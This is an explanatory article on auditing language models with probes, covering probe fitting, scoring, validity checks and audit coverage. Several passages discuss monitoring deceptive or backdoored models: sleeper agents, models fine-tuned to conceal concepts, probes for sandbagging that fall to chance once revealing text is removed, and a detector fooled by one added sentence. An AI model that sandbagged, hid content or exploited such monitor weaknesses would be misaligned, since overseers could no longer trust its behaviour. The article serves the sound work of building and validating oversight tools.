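# Auditing language models with probes: finding designated or hidden content, and what limits coverage

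## Reading a language model's internal states with probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal states as input and predicts some property from them, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack or which word a model has been trained not to reveal. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Researchers have used probes for about ten years to study what networks represent, and AI companies now run them as safety monitors on deployed language models. Probes are also useful for auditing. If an auditor asks a model whether it holds certain content, the answer may be false or evasive, but a probe provides evidence that doesn't depend on the text the model generates.

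### From tokens to activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention block brings information from other positions in the text to each position. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step as a sum (leaving out a rescaling operation):

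vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

A token's vector at layer 20 is its initial vector plus everything that twenty attention blocks and twenty MLPs have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A text of 500 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 20,000 activations, so the auditor has to choose which to read. The chosen layer and position is the reading point, which Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, calls the tap. The choice of position limits what a probe can find, because a model that works from left to right has not yet processed the later part of the text. In Dingeto's synthetic texts, linear predictors recovered nothing, in any run, about facts that came only after the reading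 point. Results also depend on the layer. For sentiment, they usually peak in the middle layers and decline towards the last, according to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

Studies differ in which tokens their probes read. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reads the last token of the prompt at six layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for cyberattacks, reads every token at one middle layer and combines the results. The method of combining them strongly affected the miss rate. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks embedded in very long ones, where a few harmful sentences sit among large amounts of code. A more elaborate probe, which averages only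 within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, missed 3% of the long ones.

### The linear probe and how to fit one

The standard probe is linear. It computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b is a single number. The dot means that one multiplies each weight by the matching entry of h and adds up the products. A logistic function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

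p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and p approaches 1 for large positive scores and 0 for large negative ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

Linear probes are usually justified by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim that a concept is represented linearly is meaningful only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. Some concepts are not linear, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. The definition of the feature can also decide the result. In their example, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones. When the researchers changed the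 labels to "my stone" and "your stone", linear probes on the same model reached 99%. An auditor who had used only the first labels would have badly underestimated what was readable. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer can detect some of what a linear probe misses, but their results are harder to interpret.

Bau Lab's course tutorial *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* lists four steps for fitting a probe: extracting the activations, freezing the model, training the classifier and evaluating it on held-out data. The labelled texts have to be collected first. Duan's set-up, for example, has four monitors, which detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests as distinct from safe ones that resemble them. For each monitor, Duan collected up to 1,000 labelled prompts, half of them positive where possible, and removed exact duplicates. Duan then ran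 the model on every prompt and saved the activation at the reading point. Duan used 70% of the prompts for fitting and the remaining 30% for testing, and kept prompts built from the same template on the same side of the split, since a probe could otherwise score well by recognising templates.

To fit the probe, an algorithm adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct label shrinks. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the best overall.

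As a small example with invented numbers, suppose activations have two entries instead of thousands, the label is "this text is about a medicine", and fitting has so far produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5.

- A text with activation (1.5, 0.5) has the score 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, so p = 0.88.
- A text with activation (0.2, 1.0) has the score −1.1, so p = 0.25.
- A text with activation (0.6, 0.6) has the score 0.1, so p = 0.52, which is hardly a verdict.

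Suppose the text at (0.6, 0.6) is in the fitting part and its correct label is "no". The error is then 0.52, and the algorithm lowers each weight in proportion to that error and to the matching entry of the activation. With a step size of 1, w becomes (1.685, −1.315), b becomes −1.025, and p for this text drops to 0.31. A real fit averages these corrections over all the fitting texts and repeats them until the penalty stops falling. The auditor then keeps w and b fixed and computes p for the test texts, which were not used in the fitting.

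Even a test set that shares no examples with the fitting data can be too easy if it closely resembles that data. Kramár and colleagues therefore drew their test sets from different distributions. For example, they chose the probe's threshold using ordinary, harmless prompts unrelated to programming, while the harmless prompts in the test were all about programming.

### Scoring a probe

To turn the probe's probability p into a verdict, the auditor needs a threshold, or preferably two, with the option to abstain when p falls between them. Suppose the auditor counts p of at least 0.8 as "present" and p of at most 0.2 as "absent", and abstains in between. The table gives invented results for 200 test texts, 50 of which actually contain the content.

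| | Verdict "present" | Abstention | Verdict "absent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content really present | 36 | 8 | 6 | 50 |
| Content really absent | 4 | 14 | 132 | 150 |

Precision is the share of "present" verdicts that are correct, which is 36 of 40, or 90%. Recall is the share of real cases that the auditor catches, which is 36 of 50, or 72%. Excluding abstentions raises recall to 36 of 42, or 86%, so a report should state whether its recall figure includes them. The false-positive rate is the share of texts without the content that receive a "present" verdict, which is 4 of 150, or 2.7%. The auditor abstains on 22 of the 200 texts, or 11%. Moving the thresholds further apart usually reduces wrong verdicts but increases abstentions.

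Precision depends heavily on how common the content is. If only 100 of 100,000 texts contain it, a probe with the same recall and false-positive rate catches 72 of the 100 and raises 2,664 false alarms, so precision falls from 90% to under 3%. Operators of monitors therefore care a lot about false positives. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. The false-positive rate depends on which harmless texts one tests. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary programming prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security.

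AUC avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two positive texts have p = 0.88 and 0.52 and two negative texts have 0.60 and 0.25, the positive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. On the models for which Duan fitted them, Duan's probes had median AUCs of 0.99 for distinguishing unsafe requests from ones that only look unsafe, 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.95 for harmful prompts and 0.85 for personal information. A probe with a high AUC can still have poor recall when the operator allows very few false alarms, so Duan also records recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

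### From layer classifiers to safety monitors

The method comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to many layers of a trained image network and had each one predict the picture's category. They compared the probes to thermometers because they measure the network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. They also recognized that a probe can use labels other than the network's own categories, to test whether a given part of the model contains information about any chosen factor.

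Language researchers adopted probes quickly, and between 2016 and 2019 they used them to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, according to a review by Barez and colleagues. Safety researchers began using probes later. In a 2024 experiment described in the same review, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They averaged a model's activations over a few statements in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average for "no" answers. The resulting direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, though none of the statements contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The score is less impressive given their explanation that activations with and without the trigger lay so far apart that many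 directions would have separated them.

Probes became attractive in production because they require little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so monitoring adds only the work of running the probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), reports that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the monitor. Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in Gemini, its main language model. Kramár and colleagues also made practical use of abstention by having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a larger model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe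 or the larger model alone, although the error bars were wide.

### What an auditor may want to know

A monitor judges one prompt after another. An auditor wants to know something about the model, and that can mean quite different things.

The simplest request concerns designated content, that is, items on a list fixed in advance. Does this activation carry the fact that the customer is a minor, or that the contract has expired? A supervised probe can answer this directly, because the auditor can name the item and therefore collect labelled examples of it. (Dingeto uses the word more narrowly, for content that a model's training has specifically aimed to keep readable.)

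Hidden content is what a model holds but does not state when asked. A probe can detect what the model holds, but the auditor still has to question the model to find out whether it states it. The auditor also needs candidates for the hidden content in order to train the probe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied 20 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal one of five concepts. Linear probes on the averaged activations of the models' responses predicted the concealed concept with high accuracy, even on prompts unrelated to it. But the researchers knew the five concepts and could use them to label the activations. An auditor with no idea what the secret might be would have had no labels to fit a probe with.

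An auditor cannot use supervised probes to find out whether a model holds content that nobody thought to list. Even a thousand probes, each trained to detect one item, would not show whether the model holds an item outside that set.

Other tools are meant to find content that nobody specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. People or other models then have to work out what each direction stands for. Barez and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for exploring what a model represents, and probes for when the concept is already chosen. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary words. An activation oracle is a closely related model that takes an activation and a question and answers in text. Verbalizers and activation oracles can mention things nobody thought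 to look for, but their fluent answers may be false. One way to check a specific claim is to use a probe for it.

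## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Suppose an auditor trains a probe to detect whether a customer is a minor, and it reaches an AUC of 0.95 on held-out texts. At best, this shows that the information can be decoded at the point where the probe reads the model. It doesn't show that the model acts on the customer's age, or that the probe found anything a reader of the text would have missed. Even decodability may not hold, because a worthless probe sometimes scores well above the chance level of 0.5.

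### What "decodable" means

Content is decodable at a reading point if a newly trained probe, with its type and amount of training data stated, predicts that content on held-out examples better than a suitable baseline does. Changing any of these conditions can change whether the content counts as decodable.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, audited tools meant to detect breaches of written rules, such as limits on how long a company may keep personal data. For one test, they built 208 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair describe the same situation word for word, but one includes a rule that permits it and the other a rule that forbids it. They read the last token's activation in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A direction they had fitted earlier on other compliance cases, using the difference of class means, had an AUC of 0.502. Refitting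 it on the pairs with the same method raised the AUC to 0.736. A logistic probe reached 0.874 and a small nonlinear probe 0.887.

So the same activations can appear anything from "not decodable" to "fairly well decodable", depending on the probe and its training data. The score of 0.736 is only slightly better than the AUC of 0.71 achieved using simple cues in the wording of the rule. Sadhu and colleagues point out a problem with the two higher scores. In this set the kind of rule alone determines the label, so a probe could succeed by recognising permissive rules without relating them to the case.

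On OmniCompliance, the study's main dataset, which covers 20 regulatory domains, AUC varied with the amount of labelled data and the point in the text where the probe was read. A difference-of-means probe had an AUC of 0.888 with two labelled pairs per domain, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty. Reordering the text to end on the rule instead of the case lowered the AUC to 0.668.

A probe's accuracy shows how well it can decode content from a model's activations. Low accuracy doesn't rule out that the content is present in a form the probe cannot read. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the content. The probe may also have learned something that often accompanies the content, such as the mention of a school in texts about minors. And if the content is obvious from the text, the auditor doesn't need a probe to find it.

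### Why the activation holds no more than the input

When the model's weights are fixed and it adds no random noise, the activation is a function of the input. Information theory then sets a limit, the data-processing inequality:

I(activation; label) ≤ I(input; label)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The limit holds because anyone who has the input can run the model and obtain the activation, so the activation adds no information about the label beyond what the input already provides.

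The claim that "the activation contains information about the customer's age" is weak if the text mentions the age. It would also be true of a network with random weights, as long as the network gives different texts different activations.

The limit applies to labels that describe the input, not to labels that describe the model. In the study of 20 models that each conceal one of five concepts, the same prompt can go to every model, so the prompt contains no information about which concept a model conceals. The activations can reveal the concept because the models' weights differ.

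Probes are still useful for labels that describe the input, because mutual information ignores how hard it is to extract an answer. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by restricting the reader to a stated family of predictors V, for example all linear probes:

usable information = H_V(label) − H_V(label | input)

The first term is the lowest average penalty that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing the input, and the second is the lowest average penalty when it sees the input. The penalty is the cross-entropy in bits, so assigning a probability of 0.5 to the correct label gives a penalty of one bit. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V is restricted, processing the input can increase usable information.

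For example, suppose a text states whether the customer is in France (x₁ = 1) or Germany (x₁ = 0), and likewise for the warehouse (x₂), with all four combinations equally common. The label is whether the parcel crosses the border, which happens when x₁ and x₂ differ. No linear probe on x₁ and x₂ does better than answering 0.5 every time, so the penalty stays at one bit and the usable information is zero. Suppose a layer of the model then adds a third number, x₃ = x₁ × x₂. Now x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ equals 1 when the parcel crosses the border and 0 when it doesn't, so a linear probe can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

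The model can also contribute knowledge stored in its weights. The sentence "She flew to the capital of Australia" identifies the destination as Canberra without naming it, and a word-counting classifier trained on a few hundred examples cannot make that link. A model that has learned the fact may represent the city directly in its activations, where a simple probe can read it. An auditor therefore usually wants to know how much better a simple classifier does with the activations than with the words.

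Sadhu and colleagues' main hypothesis was that activations carry information about compliance beyond the surface of the text. To test it, they removed the part of the probe's score that vocabulary, sentiment, length and entropy could predict. The remainder had an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions put through the same procedure, and it beat them in 18 of 20 domains. The activations do seem to add information, although the probe's advantage over simple text classifiers was small.

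### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can learn the task from its labelled examples without much help from the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. *Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on interpretability, describes the common version, in which the researcher randomly assigns a label to each word type. A coin toss might put "bank" in class A and "river" in class B, and each word keeps its class wherever it occurs. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

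Suppose two probes classify the same 1,000 test words as nouns or other words. The figures are invented.

| Probe | Correct on the real task | Correct on the control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 920 (92%) | 610 (61%) | 31 points |
| With a large nonlinear layer | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) | 5 points |

The nonlinear probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on randomly assigned labels, so its 95% accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents nouns. The linear probe's 92% is better evidence. For probes that judge whole prompts, an auditor could run the same check by assigning a random label to each customer name or template instead of each word.

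A control task only tests for memorisation. A probe that relies on the word "school" to detect minors would still do badly on random labels, so it would look selective.

### Evidence that is already in the text

A monitor for cyberattack requests can rely on the words of the request, since those words make the prompt dangerous. Relying on the prompt's words would defeat the purpose of a probe for hidden content. If a passage in the prompt tells a model to underperform on purpose, for example, a probe can score well by detecting the passage rather than the underperformance.

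In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When they filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Boxo and colleagues also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour, to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

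The sandbagging result is more worrying, because 0.51 is chance. The comparison with model organisms changes the model as well as the text, so missing words may not account for the whole drop. But the filtering experiment also suggests that the words matter, and that a high AUC for sandbagging means little until someone has removed the words that give it away. It is also unclear how well models with planted behaviours represent real ones.

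Text can also reveal the answer in less obvious ways. For each of seven public compliance benchmarks, Sadhu and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier that never saw the rule. On DynaBench, the classifier had an AUC of 0.982, while their activation probe, which read only the first 512 tokens, had 0.784. On AIReg-Bench, which human experts labeled, the classifier had 0.957 and the probe 0.943. They concluded that four of the seven benchmarks could not show whether a probe detects more than vocabulary and style.

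### Correlated attributes

Two probes can be equally accurate and still measure different things. Klein (2026) gives a short proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be the content of interest and N a nuisance attribute that may be correlated with it, where both are 0 or 1. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe scores positive cases 1 or 1.5 and negative cases 0 or 0.5, so it still ranks every positive case above every negative one. Both probes have an AUC of 1, but only the second probe's score changes when N changes and T stays the same.

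To see how much this matters, Klein fitted 70 linear probes in each of four settings, on activations from two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. In restaurant reviews, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was surgeon versus nurse and the nuisance was gender. The other two settings used Amazon reviews, where the target was negative sentiment and the nuisance was either negation words or first-person wording. In the most correlated training data, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of examples.

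Klein then measured how far the probe's score moved when only the nuisance in a test text was edited, as a share of the average score gap between the two target classes. A value of 0 means the edits had no net effect, and a value of 1 means they moved the score as far as a real change of class would. People wrote the restaurant edits, a language model wrote the others, and two language-model judges filtered out edits that changed too much besides the nuisance.

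| Setting (activations from Qwen2.5-7B) | Shift caused by editing only the nuisance |
|---|---|
| Service, with food edited | 0.54–0.83 |
| Occupation, with gender edited | 0.09–0.42 |
| Sentiment, with first-person wording edited | 0.11–0.22 |
| Sentiment, with negation edited | 0.03–0.12 |

These ranges cover only probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's. Even with these probes, rewriting the sentence about the food moved some "service" scores most of the way to the opposite verdict, and the probes' AUCs did not reveal this. Across settings, the rank correlation between a probe's AUC and its sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to +0.38.

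The training data caused most of the problem. First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive Amazon reviews (66% and 68%), so it does not normally indicate sentiment. Probes still relied on it when it was linked to sentiment in Klein's training sample. With a balanced sample, the net effect fell to within 0.08 of zero in three of the settings, but for restaurants it was still as high as 0.28 on Qwen.

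Klein also tried two remedies that require labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. The first is choosing among probes by their accuracy on cases where target and nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food. The second is removing the nuisance's direction from the activations before fitting the probe. Together they reduced the gender effect on Qwen from 0.22 to 0.03 and the food effect from 0.69 to 0.34, while the AUC fell by at most 0.007 on average. They help only with nuisances that someone has already thought of. The edited texts are also imperfect, since the two judges agreed only poorly to moderately.

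Sadhu and colleagues found a more extreme case. Each OmniCompliance case combines a rule with a scenario, and their probe, which was meant to detect whether the scenario breaks the rule, had an AUC of 0.952. When they deleted the rule and refitted the probe, the AUC was 0.955, and it was the same when they substituted a rule from an unrelated domain. When they kept the rule and deleted the scenario, it was 0.563. The probe had learned to recognize scenarios that sound like violations. A sentiment direction they had fitted on film reviews did nearly as well on these cases, with an average AUC of 0.914.

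The detector was also easy to mislead. Adding one sentence in a compliant tone to the end of a case reversed the verdict on 72% of the violations it had caught, compared with 3% for a word-counting classifier. An auditor relying on the detector's score of 0.952 could have wrongly reported that the model represents whether a given rule has been broken.

### What a failed probe leaves open

The dataset may be at fault rather than the probe, since a probe does not need the rule if the scenario alone predicts the label. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a test in which neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the label on its own. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant account if the balance is under a limit.

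| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: $1,000 retail, $5,000 institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Limits: $5,000 retail, $1,000 institutional | Compliant | Violation |

As in the parcel example, the label depends on a combination. There were 200 such groups of four. On the one-billion-parameter Llama model, fresh probes scored at chance, with 0.502 for difference of means, 0.507 for logistic regression and 0.501 for a small nonlinear probe. Larger models gave a weak signal. The best score was 0.670, from a nonlinear probe on Qwen3-8B. That probe got all four cases right in 11% of groups, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing.

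The probes' low accuracy does not show that these models cannot work out the answer, because the probes tested only one reading point, before the model had reasoned through the problem. Llama-3.1-8B was at chance (0.507) when it had to give a verdict in a single token, and a logistic probe on its activations reached only 0.616. When it could first reason step by step in text, its AUC was 0.849 and it got 74% of groups right. The step-by-step result comes from 40 groups and one prompt, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference is large.

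A linear probe can also fail because of the shape of the representation. Suppose a model represents "early in the text" by points spread evenly around a small circle and "late in the text" by points spread evenly around a larger circle with the same centre. Along any direction a linear probe could use, both classes are spread symmetrically about the centre, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. A probe that can compute the distance from the centre separates them perfectly. Similar shapes occur in real networks. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric rings, and language models that arrange numbers along spirals.

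On ordinary compliance data, nonlinear probes did only modestly better than linear ones. A nonlinear probe raised the AUC on OmniCompliance from 0.952 to 0.966. In the test with paired rules, it scored 0.013 higher than the logistic probe on the smallest model and no higher on Llama-3.1-8B. Switching from one linear method, difference of means, to another, logistic regression, raised the score on the smallest model by 0.138. An auditor whose first linear probe fails should probably try a better linear probe before a nonlinear one, especially since added capacity tends to reduce selectivity.

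Failed probes, however many, show only that those probes, with that much data, did not find the content at that reading point. Proving that the content is absent requires a different kind of argument, such as showing that the text mentions the fact only after the reading point.

### Readable content and the model's behaviour

A model may carry information that never affects its answers. *Probes and Validity* mentions two ways this can happen. The information may appear too late in the computation, or it may lie in a part of the activation that does not affect the output. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

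Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and read the activation just before it answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to write each activation as a sum of features, where feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that varies from text to text. The probe's score splits up in the same way:

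w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

One ranking of the autoencoder's 16,384 features used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe. A second ranking used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would have produced fewer than one.

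Next they removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing a set of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones did. In a stricter test, they chose the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half. The difference was then smaller, with shared features changing 12% of answers and probe-only features changing 8.5%.

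The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction, 18% of answers changed, so the direction captures something the model uses. They could not pick out the important features from the probe's weights alone, but when they also considered how active each feature was, they found a set of 16 that changed 17.6% of answers. Removing the 16 shared features did not make the model honest. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from one layer of one model.

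Content that a probe can read sometimes has almost no measurable effect, as Dingeto found for content that training had deliberately kept readable. An auditor may be able to show that a model holds a fact by decoding it, but needs an intervention to predict what the model will do with that fact.

### Where chance really lies

For a probe fixed in advance, chance is an AUC of 0.5. But auditors usually try many layers and keep the best one, which raises the score of even a useless probe. Sadhu and colleagues measured this effect by drawing random directions, selecting the best of 17 layers on validation data exactly as they had for the real probe, and scoring the winner on separate test data. The average AUC was 0.714. It was 0.775 with a larger search, like the one they had used for a direction associated with refusals.

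Using separate test data doesn't remove the effect of selecting the best layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random direction at each layer is equally likely to have an AUC of 0.7 or 0.3, so the average without selection is 0.5. An auditor who keeps the best of 17 layers gets 0.7 unless all 17 come out at 0.3, which has a 1 in 131,072 chance. The 0.7 also holds up on new texts, because the selected direction does point partly along the difference between the classes, even though it does so by chance.

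The probe's 0.952 is therefore 0.238 above its floor, although a comparison with 0.5 would suggest a margin of 0.452. Sadhu and colleagues found lower floors, between 0.50 and 0.65, on two unrelated tasks: judging the truth of statements and the sentiment of film reviews. More data didn't eliminate the effect, and the sentiment floor was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs. Because the floor varies, each audit has to measure its own by running random directions through its own search.

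Simple text baselines can be even harder to beat. Before running their experiments, Sadhu and colleagues decided that the probe had to beat the best trivial baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of 20 domains. It did so in 11, with an average lead of 0.027. An earlier calculation had given 13, enough to pass, because a filter on file names had silently dropped the strongest baseline, the sentiment direction, and a rounding error had wrongly counted one domain as a success.

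Negative controls can also go wrong. Dingeto audited a released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B and used probes to estimate how many of a text's specific facts could be read from an activation. For the control, Dingeto scored each probe's predictions against the activation of a different document. The control should have scored at chance but scored higher, at 0.163, because Dingeto had made the pairs by shifting the dataset by one row, and neighbouring rows were often two positions in the same document, with the same facts. Shifting by half the dataset brought the control down to chance.

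If ten rows come from five documents, two rows each, a shift of one row leaves five of the ten pairs within the same document, and a shift of five rows leaves none. An inflated control narrows the gap between the real result and supposed chance, so content looks less readable than it is. This error would have favoured Dingeto's argument that most specific facts were hard to read.

### Checks before a probe result counts as evidence

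For the probe that detects minors, an auditor would need to do roughly the following.

1. Fix the claim before fitting anything: the model version, the reading point, the kind of probe, the number of training examples, the test set and the margin that will count as success.
2. Split the texts by document and customer as well as by template. If some overlap is unavoidable, rescore the probe on the test cases without it. In OmniCompliance, 68% of test cases shared a rule with the training data, but the AUC barely changed when Sadhu and colleagues left those cases out.
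3. Train a text-only classifier on the same examples, then test the probe again after deleting passages that state the customer's age.
4. Send random directions through the same choice of layers and settings, and run a control task with random labels if the probe has enough capacity to memorise.
5. List attributes that tend to accompany the content, such as mentions of school or parents. Test on cases where they disagree with it, for instance an adult teacher, and on pairs of texts that differ only in the attribute.
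6. If the report will say that the model uses the customer's age, alter the activation and measure whether the model's answers change, with random alterations of the same size for comparison.

A negative result needs a positive control, which shows that the procedure could have found something. Sadhu and colleagues found that deleting the rule made no difference to their compliance probe, so they checked whether information about the rule had reached the point where the probe read activations. It had, since they could tell a relevant rule from an irrelevant one with an AUC of 0.90 using the same kind of activations.

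## How much of a model's content an auditor can check

The checks so far concern one probe for one item. An audit usually has to deal with many claims, and the auditor will be able to judge only some of them. Coverage is the share that the auditor can judge:

coverage = claims with a confident verdict / all claims in question

Coverage equals one minus the abstention rate. In the invented example with 200 test texts, the auditor abstained on 22, so coverage was 178 of 200, or 89%.

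Coverage is the share of the claims in question that an auditor judges, which differs from both precision and recall. An auditor who judges only the ten easiest claims out of 1,000 may get all ten right, giving 100% precision but only 1% coverage. An auditor who tosses a coin for every claim has 100% coverage and has learned nothing. A coverage figure therefore needs an error rate beside it. It also needs a statement of which claims count as "in question", because leaving out the hard ones raises coverage without improving the audit.

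### A sandbox with known answers

Checking whether the verdicts are right, unlike counting abstentions, requires knowing the truth. Dingeto built a testbed of short synthetic stories in which the truth is always known. A program fills five slots in a fixed template and adds random filler sentences. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead.

| Slot | Possible values | Position in the story |
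|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | Before the reading point, and again after it |
| Place | 12 | Before the reading point only |
| Object | 12 | Before the reading point only |
| Activity | 8 | After the reading point only |
| Ending | 8 | After the reading point only |

Keeping the name past the reading point helps a model predict the next word, because the name comes up again. The place and the object are not needed again, so they tend to fade. The activation cannot contain the activity or the ending, because they come after the reading point and the program picks them at random.

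Dingeto trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on 120,000 such stories and read the 256-number activation at layer 4. A verbalizer then described each activation in a sentence that filled all five slots, whether or not the activation contained the answers. For the story about Mia, it got the name right but wrongly put her at a market with a mirror.

The audit compares these sentences with probes. For each slot, Dingeto fitted a fresh logistic probe that gives every possible value a probability. If the probe gives one value more than 0.9 and the verbalizer has stated a different one, the auditor flags the claim as false. If the two agree, the claim counts as verified. If no value gets more than 0.9, the auditor abstains. With 400 held-out stories there were 2,000 claims. These are the results for the ordinary model, which had learned only to predict the next word:

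| | Three earlier slots | Two later slots |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,200 | 800 |
| False claims | 733 | 698 |
| Flags | 27 | 0 |
| Correct flags | 27 | – |
| Abstention rate | 63.2% | 100% |

For the earlier slots, coverage is 37%, precision is 100% and recall is 27 of 733, or 3.7%.

The auditor's coverage was 37%, but its recall, the share of false claims it caught, was only about 3.7%, because most of its verdicts were confirmations. It judged about 442 of the 1,200 claims and flagged 27, so in the other 415 cases the probe agreed with the verbalizer. If all of those agreements were correct, the auditor reached a verdict on 415 of the 467 true claims (89%) but on only 27 of the 733 false ones. The name slot probably explains most of this difference, since it accounts for 400 claims, is the easiest slot to read, and is the one the verbalizer gets right most often.

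### Full coverage without a false claim to catch

Dingeto repeated the audit on a model trained with decodability supervision, in which small prediction heads push the model to keep listed content readable. The auditor no longer abstained on any claim about the earlier slots, so coverage rose from 37% to 100%.

However, the verbalizer for this model stated the name, place and object correctly every time, so none of the 1,200 claims was false. The experiment shows that the probes can confidently confirm true claims, but it gives no estimate of how often they would catch a false one, because recall is undefined when there are no false claims.

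The 100% also leaves out the two later slots. Across all 2,000 claims, coverage is about 22% for the ordinary model and 60% for the supervised one. In the supervised model, 706 of the 800 claims about later slots were false, about as many as one would expect from guessing among eight values. The auditor abstained on all 800. Since each explanation contains two such claims, about 98% of the explanations included at least one false claim.

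Overall, false claims fell from 1,431 to 706, and the number the detector caught fell from 27 to zero. The improvement came from the verbalizer making fewer mistakes, which is a real benefit. Abstaining on the later slots is right because no probe could have judged them, though an auditor who knows where the reading point lies can also discard claims about those slots without a probe. But describing the result as "coverage from 37% to 100%" suggests better detection, which this experiment didn't measure.

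Dingeto, the preprint's only author, ran the detector on one scenario with one random seed and one threshold. Other results from the sandbox held up over five runs and in a second scenario, but nobody has yet shown that these coverage figures do.

### Why an auditor cannot reach a verdict

The later slots illustrate only one of several limits on coverage, and the remedies differ, so it is useful to know which limit applies.

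| Limit | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| The activation lacks the content | The text mentions the content only after the reading point, and fresh probes stay at chance until the auditor moves the reading point later |
| The content is too faint | Fresh probes beat chance but are rarely confident, and a looser threshold adds many wrong verdicts |
| The threshold is too strict | A looser threshold adds verdicts that are nearly all correct |
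| The list is too short | Some claims have no matching probe |
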